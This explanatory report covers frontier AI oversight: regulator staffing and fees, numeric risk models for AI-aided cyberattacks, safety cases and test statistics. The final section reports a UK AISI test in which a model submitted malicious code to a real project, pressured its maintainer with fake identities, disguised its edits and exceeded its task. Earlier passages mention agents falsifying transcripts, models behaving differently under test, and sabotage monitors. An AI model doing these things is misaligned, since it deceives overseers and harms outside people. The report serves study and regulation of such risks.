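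The EU AI Office has much stronger legal powers. Under the AI Act it can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The European Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but many of them promoted AI research and adoption, and only one of its five original units was devoted to AI safety. The office also shares enforcement with other parts of the Commission and with national authorities. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) concludes that even with a clear legal basis, the EU's system depends on coordination and adequate institutional capacity.

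### How many evaluators a regulator would need

Obernolte's uncertainty about the right numbers is understandable, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose, purely for illustration, that five developers each release six models or major updates a year, and that each review takes ten people six weeks:

5 developers × 6 releases × 10 people × 6 weeks = 1,800 person-weeks

If each evaluator works 45 weeks a year, the regulator needs 40 full-time evaluators. CAISI's 20 to 30 employees could complete 15 to 22 of the 30 reviews if they did nothing else.

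Incidents, rule-writing and enforcement would all add to this. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which some agents falsified their transcripts, an investigator could not trust the logs without checking them. An investigation that occupied ten people for six weeks would take as much staff time as one model review.

With 40 evaluators in four teams of ten, the regulator can finish 30 reviews a year. The table shows what happens if releases increase while the number of staff stays the same.

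| Releases per developer each year | Reviews needed | Evaluators needed | Reviews waiting after one year | Wait for a new arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 40 | 0 | None |
| 9 | 45 | 60 | 15 | 6 months |
| 12 | 60 | 80 | 30 | 12 months |

If releases double, a model submitted at the end of the first year waits a year for its review to start, and its developer releases 12 more models in the meantime. The regulator would then have to delay releases, shorten reviews or allow some models to be released without review. Delays can occur even at the original rate, because releases are not evenly spaced. If all five developers submitted a model in the same week, the fifth would wait six weeks for a team.

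Six weeks is a guess, and AI tools like those METR used could shorten it. If AI halved the work in each review, 40 evaluators could handle twice as many releases. They would then need more computing power and a way to check the work of an AI system that the company under review might have built.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year. It bases this on an earlier proposal for 184 staff, which works out at about $457,000 per employee, including computing and other costs. At that rate, CAISI's current $10 million would pay for 22 people, close to its actual size. The $20 million in the House bill would pay for 44, enough for the 40 evaluators in the example but only four people for everything else, including investigating incidents, writing rules and managing the agency. Obernolte's $100 million would pay for about 219, and Mahmood's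 proposed $50 million to $100 million a year would pay for between 109 and 219.

### Who pays for a review

Established safety regulators charge the companies they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has roughly 2,800 employees and a budget of more than $900 million. Congress must approve that budget, but the law requires the commission to recover nearly all of it from fees, apart from some excluded activities. The commission bills companies a little over $300 for each hour its staff spend on an application or inspection. It also charges an annual fee of more than $5 million for each operating power reactor.

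The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992, when approvals often took more than two years. In fiscal 2026 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. In return, the agency agreed to goals such as deciding most standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review. The fees let the FDA hire many more reviewers, and decisions came much faster.

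Applied to the AI example, the nuclear commission's approach would raise $21.6 million a year, or about $4.3 million from each developer. This assumes thirty reviews a year, each taking 2,400 hours at $300 an hour, for a fee of $720,000 per review. Each fee would add less than 1% to the cost of developing a leading model. If releases doubled, the income would also double without a new vote on taxes.

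Fees would still not cover the search for dangers at companies that have not applied for anything, or the regulator's expenses before the first bills go out. They can also make an agency reluctant to upset the companies that pay them, especially when Congress must renew the fees every few years after talks with the industry, as it does with drug fees. The best arrangement would combine hourly fees for reviews, an annual fee for large developers, and a public appropriation for research, investigations and start-up costs. Congress would also have to let the agency hire as its income rose, or the extra money would do little to shorten the queue.

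### Pay and hiring

Even a well-funded regulator would struggle to recruit. Mahmood reports that the ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, and that total pay, including bonuses and awards, could not normally exceed $250,600. The median software engineer at a leading AI company earned more than $500,000. Paying 40 evaluators $250,600 each would cost just over $10 million, CAISI's entire annual budget. Paying them the industry median would cost at least $20 million, the full amount the House bill would authorize.

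Salary is only one obstacle to hiring. A recruit from an AI company may have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which could be worth far more than a year's pay. Agencies must also usually rank candidates by fixed procedures. They can skip much of this process for AI jobs until 2028, but Mahmood notes that faster hiring does not make the job more attractive.

The government can already approve "critical position pay" above the normal limit. Mahmood proposes letting each agency hire up to 20 AI experts on flexible terms, modelled on a Pentagon programme. If those terms applied to a regulator, they would cover half of the 40 evaluators. He also suggests a reserve of technologists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. This might suit an agency that wants help buying software, but a safety regulator could hardly let an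 OpenAI engineer inspect Anthropic's unreleased models and then go back to OpenAI.

The US Tech Force, which places technologists in federal agencies for one or two years, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. A regulator could use technologists on these short terms to build its testing tools quickly. But it also needs long-term staff, because an inspector who has followed a company through several models is more likely to notice when something has changed.

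### Computing power, secure facilities and clearances

Testing a frontier model can take a lot of computing power, especially when evaluators let agents work for days or repeat a test many times. Evaluators can often run these tests on the developer's computers, which is cheaper and avoids moving the model's weights, but the developer may then be able to see the questions. If the government runs the model itself, it can keep its tests secret, but it must protect a copy of the weights from foreign spies.

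Government has little computing power suited to the most sensitive tests. In 2025 the military's Central Command acquired 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips for classified work, and its chief data officer said nobody else in the Defense Department seemed to have as much on classified networks. That year, companies were routinely building data centers with tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips. Mahmood proposes secure government facilities with the equivalent of at least 100,000 H100s, perhaps within 18 months, to serve the whole national security establishment. A regulator could start with a small, well-guarded share, since running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

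Some evaluators also need security clearances. A test of whether a model could help somebody build a nuclear weapon may contain secrets, and an evaluator without clearance may not be allowed to read the answers. Investigations for the highest clearances often take more than six months. Clearances are generally open only to US citizens, and Mahmood says that most staff at AI developers are foreign nationals. A regulator that required clearance for every job would exclude much of the available talent. It could instead require clearance only for a smaller team that runs classified tests, and have other evaluators work on unclassified ones.

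Evaluators with security clearance still need to be given the right information. Knowing that a model can find software flaws is more useful if you also know which hostile groups are looking for such flaws, and what those groups still can't do themselves. The Institute for Progress wants the National Security Agency to share operational data with CAISI on how much AI helps the agency's code-breaking. It also recommends giving CAISI a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official and placing some CAISI staff inside frontier companies.

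Other agencies would need to be able to use what CAISI finds. Frazier and Rozenshtein report in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (2026) that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect power grids, hospitals and other essential services, had lost about 1,000 employees, a third of its workforce, and planned to hire just over 300. If CAISI warned that a new model could attack water systems, this agency would have to help utilities prepare. Frazier and Rozenshtein also propose using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president survey industry, to ask frontier developers every quarter about their best models, including those in internal use. This would not require a new law, but officials would need enough expertise to ask precise questions and recognize evasive answers.

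A regulator also needs lawyers who work closely with its engineers. A phrase such as "substantial modification" has legal consequences, but only somebody who understands training can say whether it should cover a small update that greatly improves a model's hacking skills. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI’s Frontier* recommends putting AI engineers beside agency lawyers. Its two writers work for Norm Ai, an AI company, and mainly want to adapt old rules so that businesses can use AI more freely. Their advice is just as sound for a regulator that wants to write strict rules and defend them in court.

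### The office in the FRONTIER Act

The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have given most of these jobs to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says this official would receive incident reports and company registrations, license private verifiers and write the detailed rules. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days, covering the minimum contents of safety frameworks, the licensing and oversight of verifiers, and which changes to a model count as substantial.

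Critics pointed out that the July bill created this post with a single line in its definitions. The bill had no section setting up an office, authorized no money, gave no special power to hire or pay experts and allowed only very limited fees. A June draft had been far more practical. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would have formally established CAISI in the Commerce Department under its own director, authorized $100 million a year for three years and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the ordinary federal scale. The July bill did not mention CAISI.

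The criticism is persuasive, especially given the deadline. Before issuing rules of this kind, an agency normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to the important ones. If it allowed 60 days for comments, it would have 120 days left to find an under secretary, hire a staff, write three sets of rules and answer the companies' objections. An engineer who applied for a high-level security clearance on the first day might still be waiting for it at the deadline. Using CAISI's existing staff, though small, would save some of that time.

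Trahan has since revised the bill, and on November 19 she announced a summary of the new version, with the full text to follow, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill would still rely on independent verifiers for testing. The government would need fewer evaluators of its own, but it would still have to check the verifiers' work. Hashim and colleagues mention no budget, hiring powers or fees for the new regulator, so their account gives no reason to think the revision has fixed the main weakness of the July bill.

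The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, would place government evaluators inside the companies, so it would need many more public employees. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long given the pace of AI. Part of the delay may be unavoidable if the government has to recruit and clear those evaluators first, but Congress could shorten it by giving CAISI money to start hiring before settling the rest of the law.

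### What readiness assessments show

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed how well prepared governments are in 24 countries, using 22 indicators and public information available by August 31, 2026. Most countries did fairly well on institutions and organization but worse on testing, verifying what companies tell them and holding anyone accountable. Fewer than 30% of the countries (seven at most) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

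This pattern is not surprising, because setting up an institute is easier than giving it the means to work. Public documents can also make a government look better prepared than it is. An assessor reading them would learn that CAISI has agreements with leading developers and a long list of duties, but would have to look further to learn that it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its findings.

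Prabhakar and colleagues use a framework to assess whether the responsible institutions in seven countries and the EU have the resources to do what official policies require of them. They mention staff who can test a system and monitor it afterwards, suitable technical infrastructure, funding that continues after the first announcement, and a way for agencies with overlapping duties to coordinate. They say the framework measures what policies provide on paper and does not predict whether enforcement will succeed.

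By these standards, CAISI most obviously lacks lasting funding and enough staff. The UK institute has more of both, but cannot compel a developer to cooperate. The EU AI Office can, but it has not yet shown that it has enough technical experts to use its powers against a company that resists.

Qiao and colleagues also found clear gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises. A government could check its own readiness with a drill. Officials would pretend that a developer had called on a Friday evening to say that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment. They would then time how long it took to find an engineer with the right clearance, get the logs and reach a lawyer who could draft an order.

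## Estimating the risk a model poses

Officials in such a drill would have to estimate how much harm the escaped model could do, and how likely that harm was, before ordering a company to shut it down. Developers face the same question whenever they release a model. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks but lets them choose the method, and the EU's Code of Practice asks for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what the state of the art is.

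### From a named harm to an estimate

An assessor starts by defining a harm precisely enough to measure it. "Cyber risk" is too vague, since it covers both a stolen password and a national blackout. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) focus on the economic damage from worms (programs that spread between computers on their own) that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. They estimate that two such worms in 2017 cost about $1 billion (WannaCry) and $10 billion (NotPetya).

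The next task is to write a threat model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model could contribute to the harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to specify the attacker, the weaknesses the attacker exploits, the techniques used at each stage and the likely impact.

The assessor then looks for the steps where the AI model helps. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of four but only a 2% chance of completing the fifth. The whole attack has about a 1.3% chance of success. An AI model that made the four easy steps certain would increase that to 2%, while one that raised the chance of completing the hard step to 20% would increase it to 13%.

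According to Halstead and Righetti, the hard step in creating a worm is writing "elite exploits", code that takes over widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. Evidence for this comes from April 2017, when a group leaked exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in both WannaCry and NotPetya. By contrast, GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* found no single technical skill holding attackers back, so testing a model for one skill would reveal little about that risk.

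Uplift is the amount by which an AI model raises a person's chance of success, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. The most direct way to measure it is to randomly assign volunteers to use either the AI model or ordinary internet access, then compare how many in each group succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by ASIS International, warns that doing such research with weapons could violate national security laws or weapons treaties. Jackson and colleagues expect the comparison to become harder as criminals use AI routinely, because it will be increasingly difficult to find out what they could do without it.

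Finally, the assessor subtracts the harm that safeguards prevent, multiplies by the size of the loss and states a range.

### A worked example

A simple formula puts these steps together:

added yearly harm = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × loss per success × share not stopped by safeguards

Suppose that criminals try 200 times a year to cripple a large company's computers. They succeed 0.5% of the time without the AI model and 1.5% of the time with it, and each success costs $500 million. Safeguards stop 60% of them from using the model, leaving 40%:

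200 × (0.015 − 0.005) × $500 million × 0.4 = $400 million a year

Without safeguards, the model would add two successful attacks a year, and with them it adds 0.8. Criminals whom the safeguards stop can still attack without the model, so the safeguards remove only the help the model would have given them.

The formula assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If the model also led 100 newcomers to make one attempt each, and safeguards stopped 60 of them, the other 40 would add 0.6 successful attacks and raise the total to $700 million.

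All these inputs are guesses. The table shows the result when one input is ten times lower or higher and the others stay the same.

| Input | Original value | Result if ten times lower | Result if ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 | $40 million | $4 billion |
| Success rate with the model | 1.5% | −$140 million | $5.8 billion |
| Success rate without it | 0.5% | $580 million | −$1.4 billion |
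| Loss per success | $500 million | $40 million | $4 billion |
| Share not stopped | 40% | $40 million | $1 billion (at the maximum of 100%) |

A negative result means that attackers would do worse with the model than without it. The success rate with the model matters most at the high end, but nobody can observe it before release. The number of attempts and the size of the losses matter almost as much, and a test of the model's abilities measures neither. Developers have some evidence about attempts. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed Anthropic's data on real attackers who had used AI, and a regulator could ask to see records of this kind.

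Several inputs can be wrong at once. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that attempts, uplift and losses are each within a factor of ten of the original values. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the 90% range for the added harm runs from about $7 million to $22 billion. A few very bad cases raise the average to about $7.6 billion, nineteen times the central estimate of $400 million, so reporting only the central estimate would badly understate the expected harm.

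Even that range may be too narrow, because the errors are probably not independent. For example, if attacks succeed more often than expected, more criminals will try them. Jackson and colleagues point out that the number of possible pairwise correlations rises from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten inputs. Most current risk models assume that the inputs are uncorrelated.

### SaferAI's nine cyberattack scenarios

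SaferAI, a French non-profit, has applied a more detailed version of this method to AI-aided cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs sending phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes. They divided the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods, and assumed that an attack fails if any step fails.

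The researchers estimated these numbers for a world without useful AI, using data from police, government agencies and security companies. They then estimated how the numbers would change if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking tests.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. They typically estimated how likely a certain kind of criminal group was to complete one step of the attack if it had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a stated difficulty. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in between. They answered alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then answered again.

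The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while damage has no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI model became more capable. Some experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as one would hope, but others hardly did. One expert's figure for AI-aided attackers was only a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

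For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, play five imaginary experts. They could compare its answers with human experts' only in the ransomware scenario, where its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's. Most of the project's results therefore depend on AI estimates that may be much too low, though nobody knows whether the nine humans' estimates were right.

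With the AI of late 2025, estimated losses rose in seven scenarios and fell in two: state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder these attackers. But the researchers also attributed part of the fall to the simulated experts' ranges, which were narrower than those in the baseline and so lowered the averages. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The finding that no single factor drove the increase across the scenarios is more useful, because it means a regulator that only counted attacks could miss attacks becoming more successful or more damaging.

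In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online summary of the project, one reader argued for asking experts directly about total damage, because a fixed chain of multiplications leaves out how criminals launch more attacks when attacks are profitable and how companies improve their defences when losses mount. The researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who give a single total may be imagining quite different scenarios. They had not yet been able to compare the two methods.

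### Estimates for worms and epidemics

For each of five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to leading states, Halstead and Righetti multiplied the chance that it could launch a major worm by the chance that it would want to, then combined the results. If one class has a 10% chance of attacking in a given year and another independently has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. Adding the two chances would give 30%, because it would double-count the years when both attack.

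Halstead and Righetti imagined an AI model, released with published weights and no safeguards, that let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits within three months. According to their risk model, this would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm. They also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, who have excelled in forecasting contests, for direct estimates. In this scenario, the median expert put the chance of a $10 billion worm in 2026 at 41%, 3.5 times the expert baseline. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, three times the superforecasters' baseline. These multiples imply baselines of about 12% and 5%, which Halstead and Righetti regarded as broadly consistent.

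Asking directly about total damage gave stranger results. Even without further AI progress, the median expert expected about $15 billion of worm damage in 2026 and the median superforecaster about $10 billion. Major worms had caused an average of around $1 billion a year since 2009, and Halstead and Righetti found the higher baselines implausible. Part of the gap may come from tiny probabilities of extreme damage. Both groups gave about a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and a 0.1% chance of $5 trillion adds $5 billion a year to the expected total. Few people can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, so asking for totals doesn't avoid the problems with SaferAI's method. The survey was also small, with eight experts in the first round and four in the second.

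In the first round, the median expert expected AI with this ability in 2032 and the median superforecaster in 2030. But after Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026, Halstead and Righetti wrote that they could not easily rule out that a similar model, released openly without safeguards, would already qualify.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made a similar estimate for epidemics started by a lone attacker. If AI helped many more science graduates make viruses and helped attackers plan, he estimated, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. This means an average of 12,000 extra deaths a year, although in most years nobody would die. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimate was an increase from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring,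 but they had read his analysis before giving their numbers. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a separate Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters, also found that experts expected a substantial increase in risk if AI models reached certain test scores.

### What nuclear power's example shows

Nuclear engineers once had a similar problem. Officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission hoped to reassure people about reactor accidents, but before the late 1960s engineers had neither the data nor an accepted method to show how rare such accidents would be, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over as regulator. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, from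 the American Nuclear Society, recounts that Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the commission, was persuaded but troubled, and wondered whether they dared begin "till we really know how".

Rasmussen's team used a method later called probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers start with an event such as a leaking pipe and follow what happens if each safety system works or fails. They also work backwards from a failed safety system to the broken pumps, power cuts and human mistakes that could cause the failure. Suppose a pipe leaks once in 1,000 years of a reactor's operation, and each of two emergency pumps fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, a leak with no cooling happens once in 10 million years of operation. If a single power cut can disable both pumps, the risk may be far higher.

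The Reactor Safety Study met fierce criticism after it came out in 1975. A review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis supported the study's method but concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then disavowed the study's executive summary. An industry response, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the study's figures were probably too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

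In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators had focused on huge pipe breaks, but the 1975 Reactor Safety Study had found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the risk. The accident showed that the study's method could identify neglected dangers, though it did not prove the study's probabilities right. Probabilistic assessment later became central to nuclear regulation, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a benchmark of less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years.

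Nobody could confirm that benchmark just by counting meltdowns. As a rule of thumb, being 95% confident that something happens less than once in 10,000 years requires about 30,000 years of observation without a case. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five large ones have melted down. Engineers rely instead on records of pumps and valves, which exist in large numbers, fail fairly often and stay much the same from year to year.

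Frontier AI has no failure records comparable to those used to assess risk in nuclear power. If five developers each went three years without a catastrophe, that would show only that the rate was probably below 20% per developer per year. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts and look up how often each one fails. Jackson and colleagues also note that the nuclear method assumes engineers can identify most ways of failing in advance, which they cannot do for a general-purpose model. Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss 1% if their mistakes were independent, but attackers adapt and can keep rewording a request until it gets past both.

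### Safety cases and what reviewers check

A developer that has no failure rates for a system can still make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), companies already make safety cases for healthcare, high-rise buildings and cars that use machine learning.

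In the ransomware example, a developer might claim that offering its model as a service will add no more than $100 million a year to losses. It could support this with three smaller claims: the model raises attackers' success rate by no more than one percentage point, filters stop at least 90% of malicious users, and criminals cannot steal the weights. If the estimates of attempts and losses are right, the first two claims put the maximum at $100 million. If a reviewer finds that the filters stop only 60%, the maximum rises to $400 million and the safety case fails. If criminals can steal the weights, the filters offer little protection.

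A reviewer therefore needs to check the evidence for each claim and how the claims fit together. The evidence has to come from the version of the model that the company will use, with the same tools and safeguards. An argument about customers may not apply to staff who use the model without filters. The reviewer should also look for missing threats and ask what result would have led the company to a different conclusion. Small doubts add up, so a reviewer who is 95% confident in each of five independent claims should be only 77% confident that all five are true. The argument applies only to the system as it was assessed, so somebody must revisit it after a major update or incident.

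Safety cases can fail when their writers assume the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review later found that the people who prepared it had largely assumed the Nimrod was already safe. An AI developer that wants to release a model is tempted to make the same assumption about the model.

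Jackson and colleagues point out that safety cases are not meant to cover every risk or to produce probabilities. They suggest using risk models for part of the evidence in a safety case. That seems sensible, since a reviewer can then question both the reasoning and the numbers.

### Where numbers run out

Some harms have no close precedent. GovAI estimated that a cyberattack on the US power grid would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cost $100 billion. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any grid cyberattack on record. An assessor can describe how such an attack might happen, but can learn almost nothing from past attacks about how often it would succeed.

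Many small harms are difficult to estimate for a different reason. Data on total losses are plentiful, but reports often do not show whether AI played any part, so an assessor can rarely say how much one model contributed. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, more than double the 2022 figure, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a mid-2026 survey. The median expert expected reported losses of $70 billion in 2031 if AI progressed rapidly and $46 billion if it progressed slowly. The $24 billion difference is 60 times the yearly harm in the worked example, yet it might not include any incident large enough to meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

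Loss of control is the hardest case because it has no agreed threat model. In the formula, criminals make the attempts, and police and security companies have some idea how many criminals there are. If the AI model were working against its developer, the number of attempts would depend on the model's goals, which nobody can yet measure reliably. The model might also recognize tests and behave differently in them. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists loss-of-control assessment as a separate research priority. SaferAI's researchers are taking a more qualitative approach to it than they took to cyberattacks.

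Assessors can still measure parts of the problem. Suppose a developer's monitors catch 95% of the sabotage that testers attempt. If the monitors had the same chance of catching each attempt by a model, they would more likely than not miss at least one of 14 attempts. The catch rate measures how good the monitors are, but not whether the model will ever attempt sabotage. Experts will also give overall probabilities. In the mid-2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2030 at 1% if AI progressed rapidly and 0.08% if it progressed slowly. Such estimates show how worried informed people are, but a regulator cannot check them step by step.

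### Levels, numbers and thresholds

Because of these difficulties, many companies prefer qualitative levels such as "low" or "high". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) accepts that precise numbers are not always feasible or appropriate. Levels are quicker to produce, and they avoid a figure like 1.05%, which readers might trust even though the true value could be ten times higher or lower. Halstead and Righetti favour numbers but also worry that people give them too much weight.

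Supporters of numerical estimates reply that anyone who rates a risk "low" is still guessing at a probability, only without writing it down. One reviewer might mean a 1-in-1,000 chance per year and another a 1-in-100,000 chance. The two would appear to agree, but for a $100 billion disaster, the expected loss is $100 million a year on the first estimate and $1 million on the second. Murray and colleagues argue that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. SaferAI's researchers add that companies can easily reinterpret a qualitative threshold when it becomes inconvenient. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

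The reply is convincing for cyberattacks and other harms that have happened before. A regulator could accept risk levels as long as each had a stated numerical range, so that "low" meant, say, a chance of less than one in 10,000 a year, and the company listed its assumptions. For loss of control, the regulator would do better to require a safety case than a probability that nobody can check.

Even a perfect estimate would not settle how much risk is acceptable. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion of damage, while OpenAI's framework covers harms of more than $100 billion. Both figures describe only the size of a harm, and a full risk threshold would also state the highest acceptable probability of that harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating the probability that AI-enabled attacks will exceed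 a set level of harm, so that a high enough probability could trigger an audit or a pause.

The wide ranges make such a rule hard to write. Suppose the law tolerates a yearly chance of up to one in 1,000 that a model contributes to a billion-dollar incident. A company's central estimate is one in 5,000, but its range runs from one in 100,000 to one in 200. The model would pass on the central estimate but fail on the upper end of the range. Lawmakers would have to decide in advance which figure counts, or each company could choose the one that suited it.

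## Judging how much test results prove

A company that puts a risk at one in 5,000 needs evidence for that number, and most of the evidence a regulator sees is test results. Test results can understate a model's danger if the testers gave it too little time or if it behaved differently under test conditions, and they can overstate the danger if the testers switched off all the safeguards that would normally stop the model.

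### What each kind of test can show

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. In a "capture-the-flag" challenge, for example, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a computer system. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of work by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level challenges 73% of the time. No model could complete one before April 2025. A single success proves the model can do the task under those conditions, but a failure proves much less, because better instructions or another attempt might have worked.

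A behavioural test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, testers might give the model a hard task and leave an unauthorized shortcut open. If the model takes the shortcut even once, it will presumably do so again sometimes, but if it never does in the tests, the testers can only put an upper limit on how often it would.

In a test of safeguards, experts try to get past a model's protections, and the main result is how much effort they needed. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's experts took to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. They could still get past every system's protections in some way. A better attacker might be faster than these experts were.

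### What a clean record allows

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of occasions. Its chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

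p ≈ 3/n

This is also where the figure of 30,000 years for nuclear reactors came from. A model that passes 1,000 tests in a row could still fail as often as 0.3% of the time, which would be 30,000 failures a day at 10 million uses a day. The true number may be zero, but 1,000 tests are too few to tell. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 30 million tests without a failure.

Real tests are rarely independent, which makes the limit looser. Testers often write a few dozen scenarios and vary the wording. If 1,000 tests consist of 50 scenarios with 20 versions each, a model that handles one version well will probably handle the other 19 well too. Statisticians adjust for this with a standard formula, in which m is the number of versions per scenario and r is the correlation between their results:

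effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 tests provide about as much information as 95 independent ones. The limit rises to about 3.2%, or roughly 315,000 failures a day. If every version of a scenario always gave the same result, the 1,000 tests would be equivalent to only 50 independent ones, and the limit would be about 6%.

Even this limit applies only to uses that resemble the tests. Customers work in languages the testers did not try, connect the model to unfamiliar software and leave it running for days. Some also look for failures. A person who finds the one request in a million that gets past the filters can send it repeatedly or post it online.

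### The UK institute's July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. As UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains, the testers gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do. On July 28 the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

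Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test across ten runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

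Nine in 43 is 21%. If the runs had been independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 36%, but one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The institute had also misconfigured some tasks, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not succeed without exceeding its instructions. That does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents exceeded their instructions even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

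During the attack, Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether that explained its actions. They summarised the record of the run up to just before the model submitted its code, as agents commonly do in long tasks. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some trials they let the model continue, with simulated tools and no internet connection. In others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

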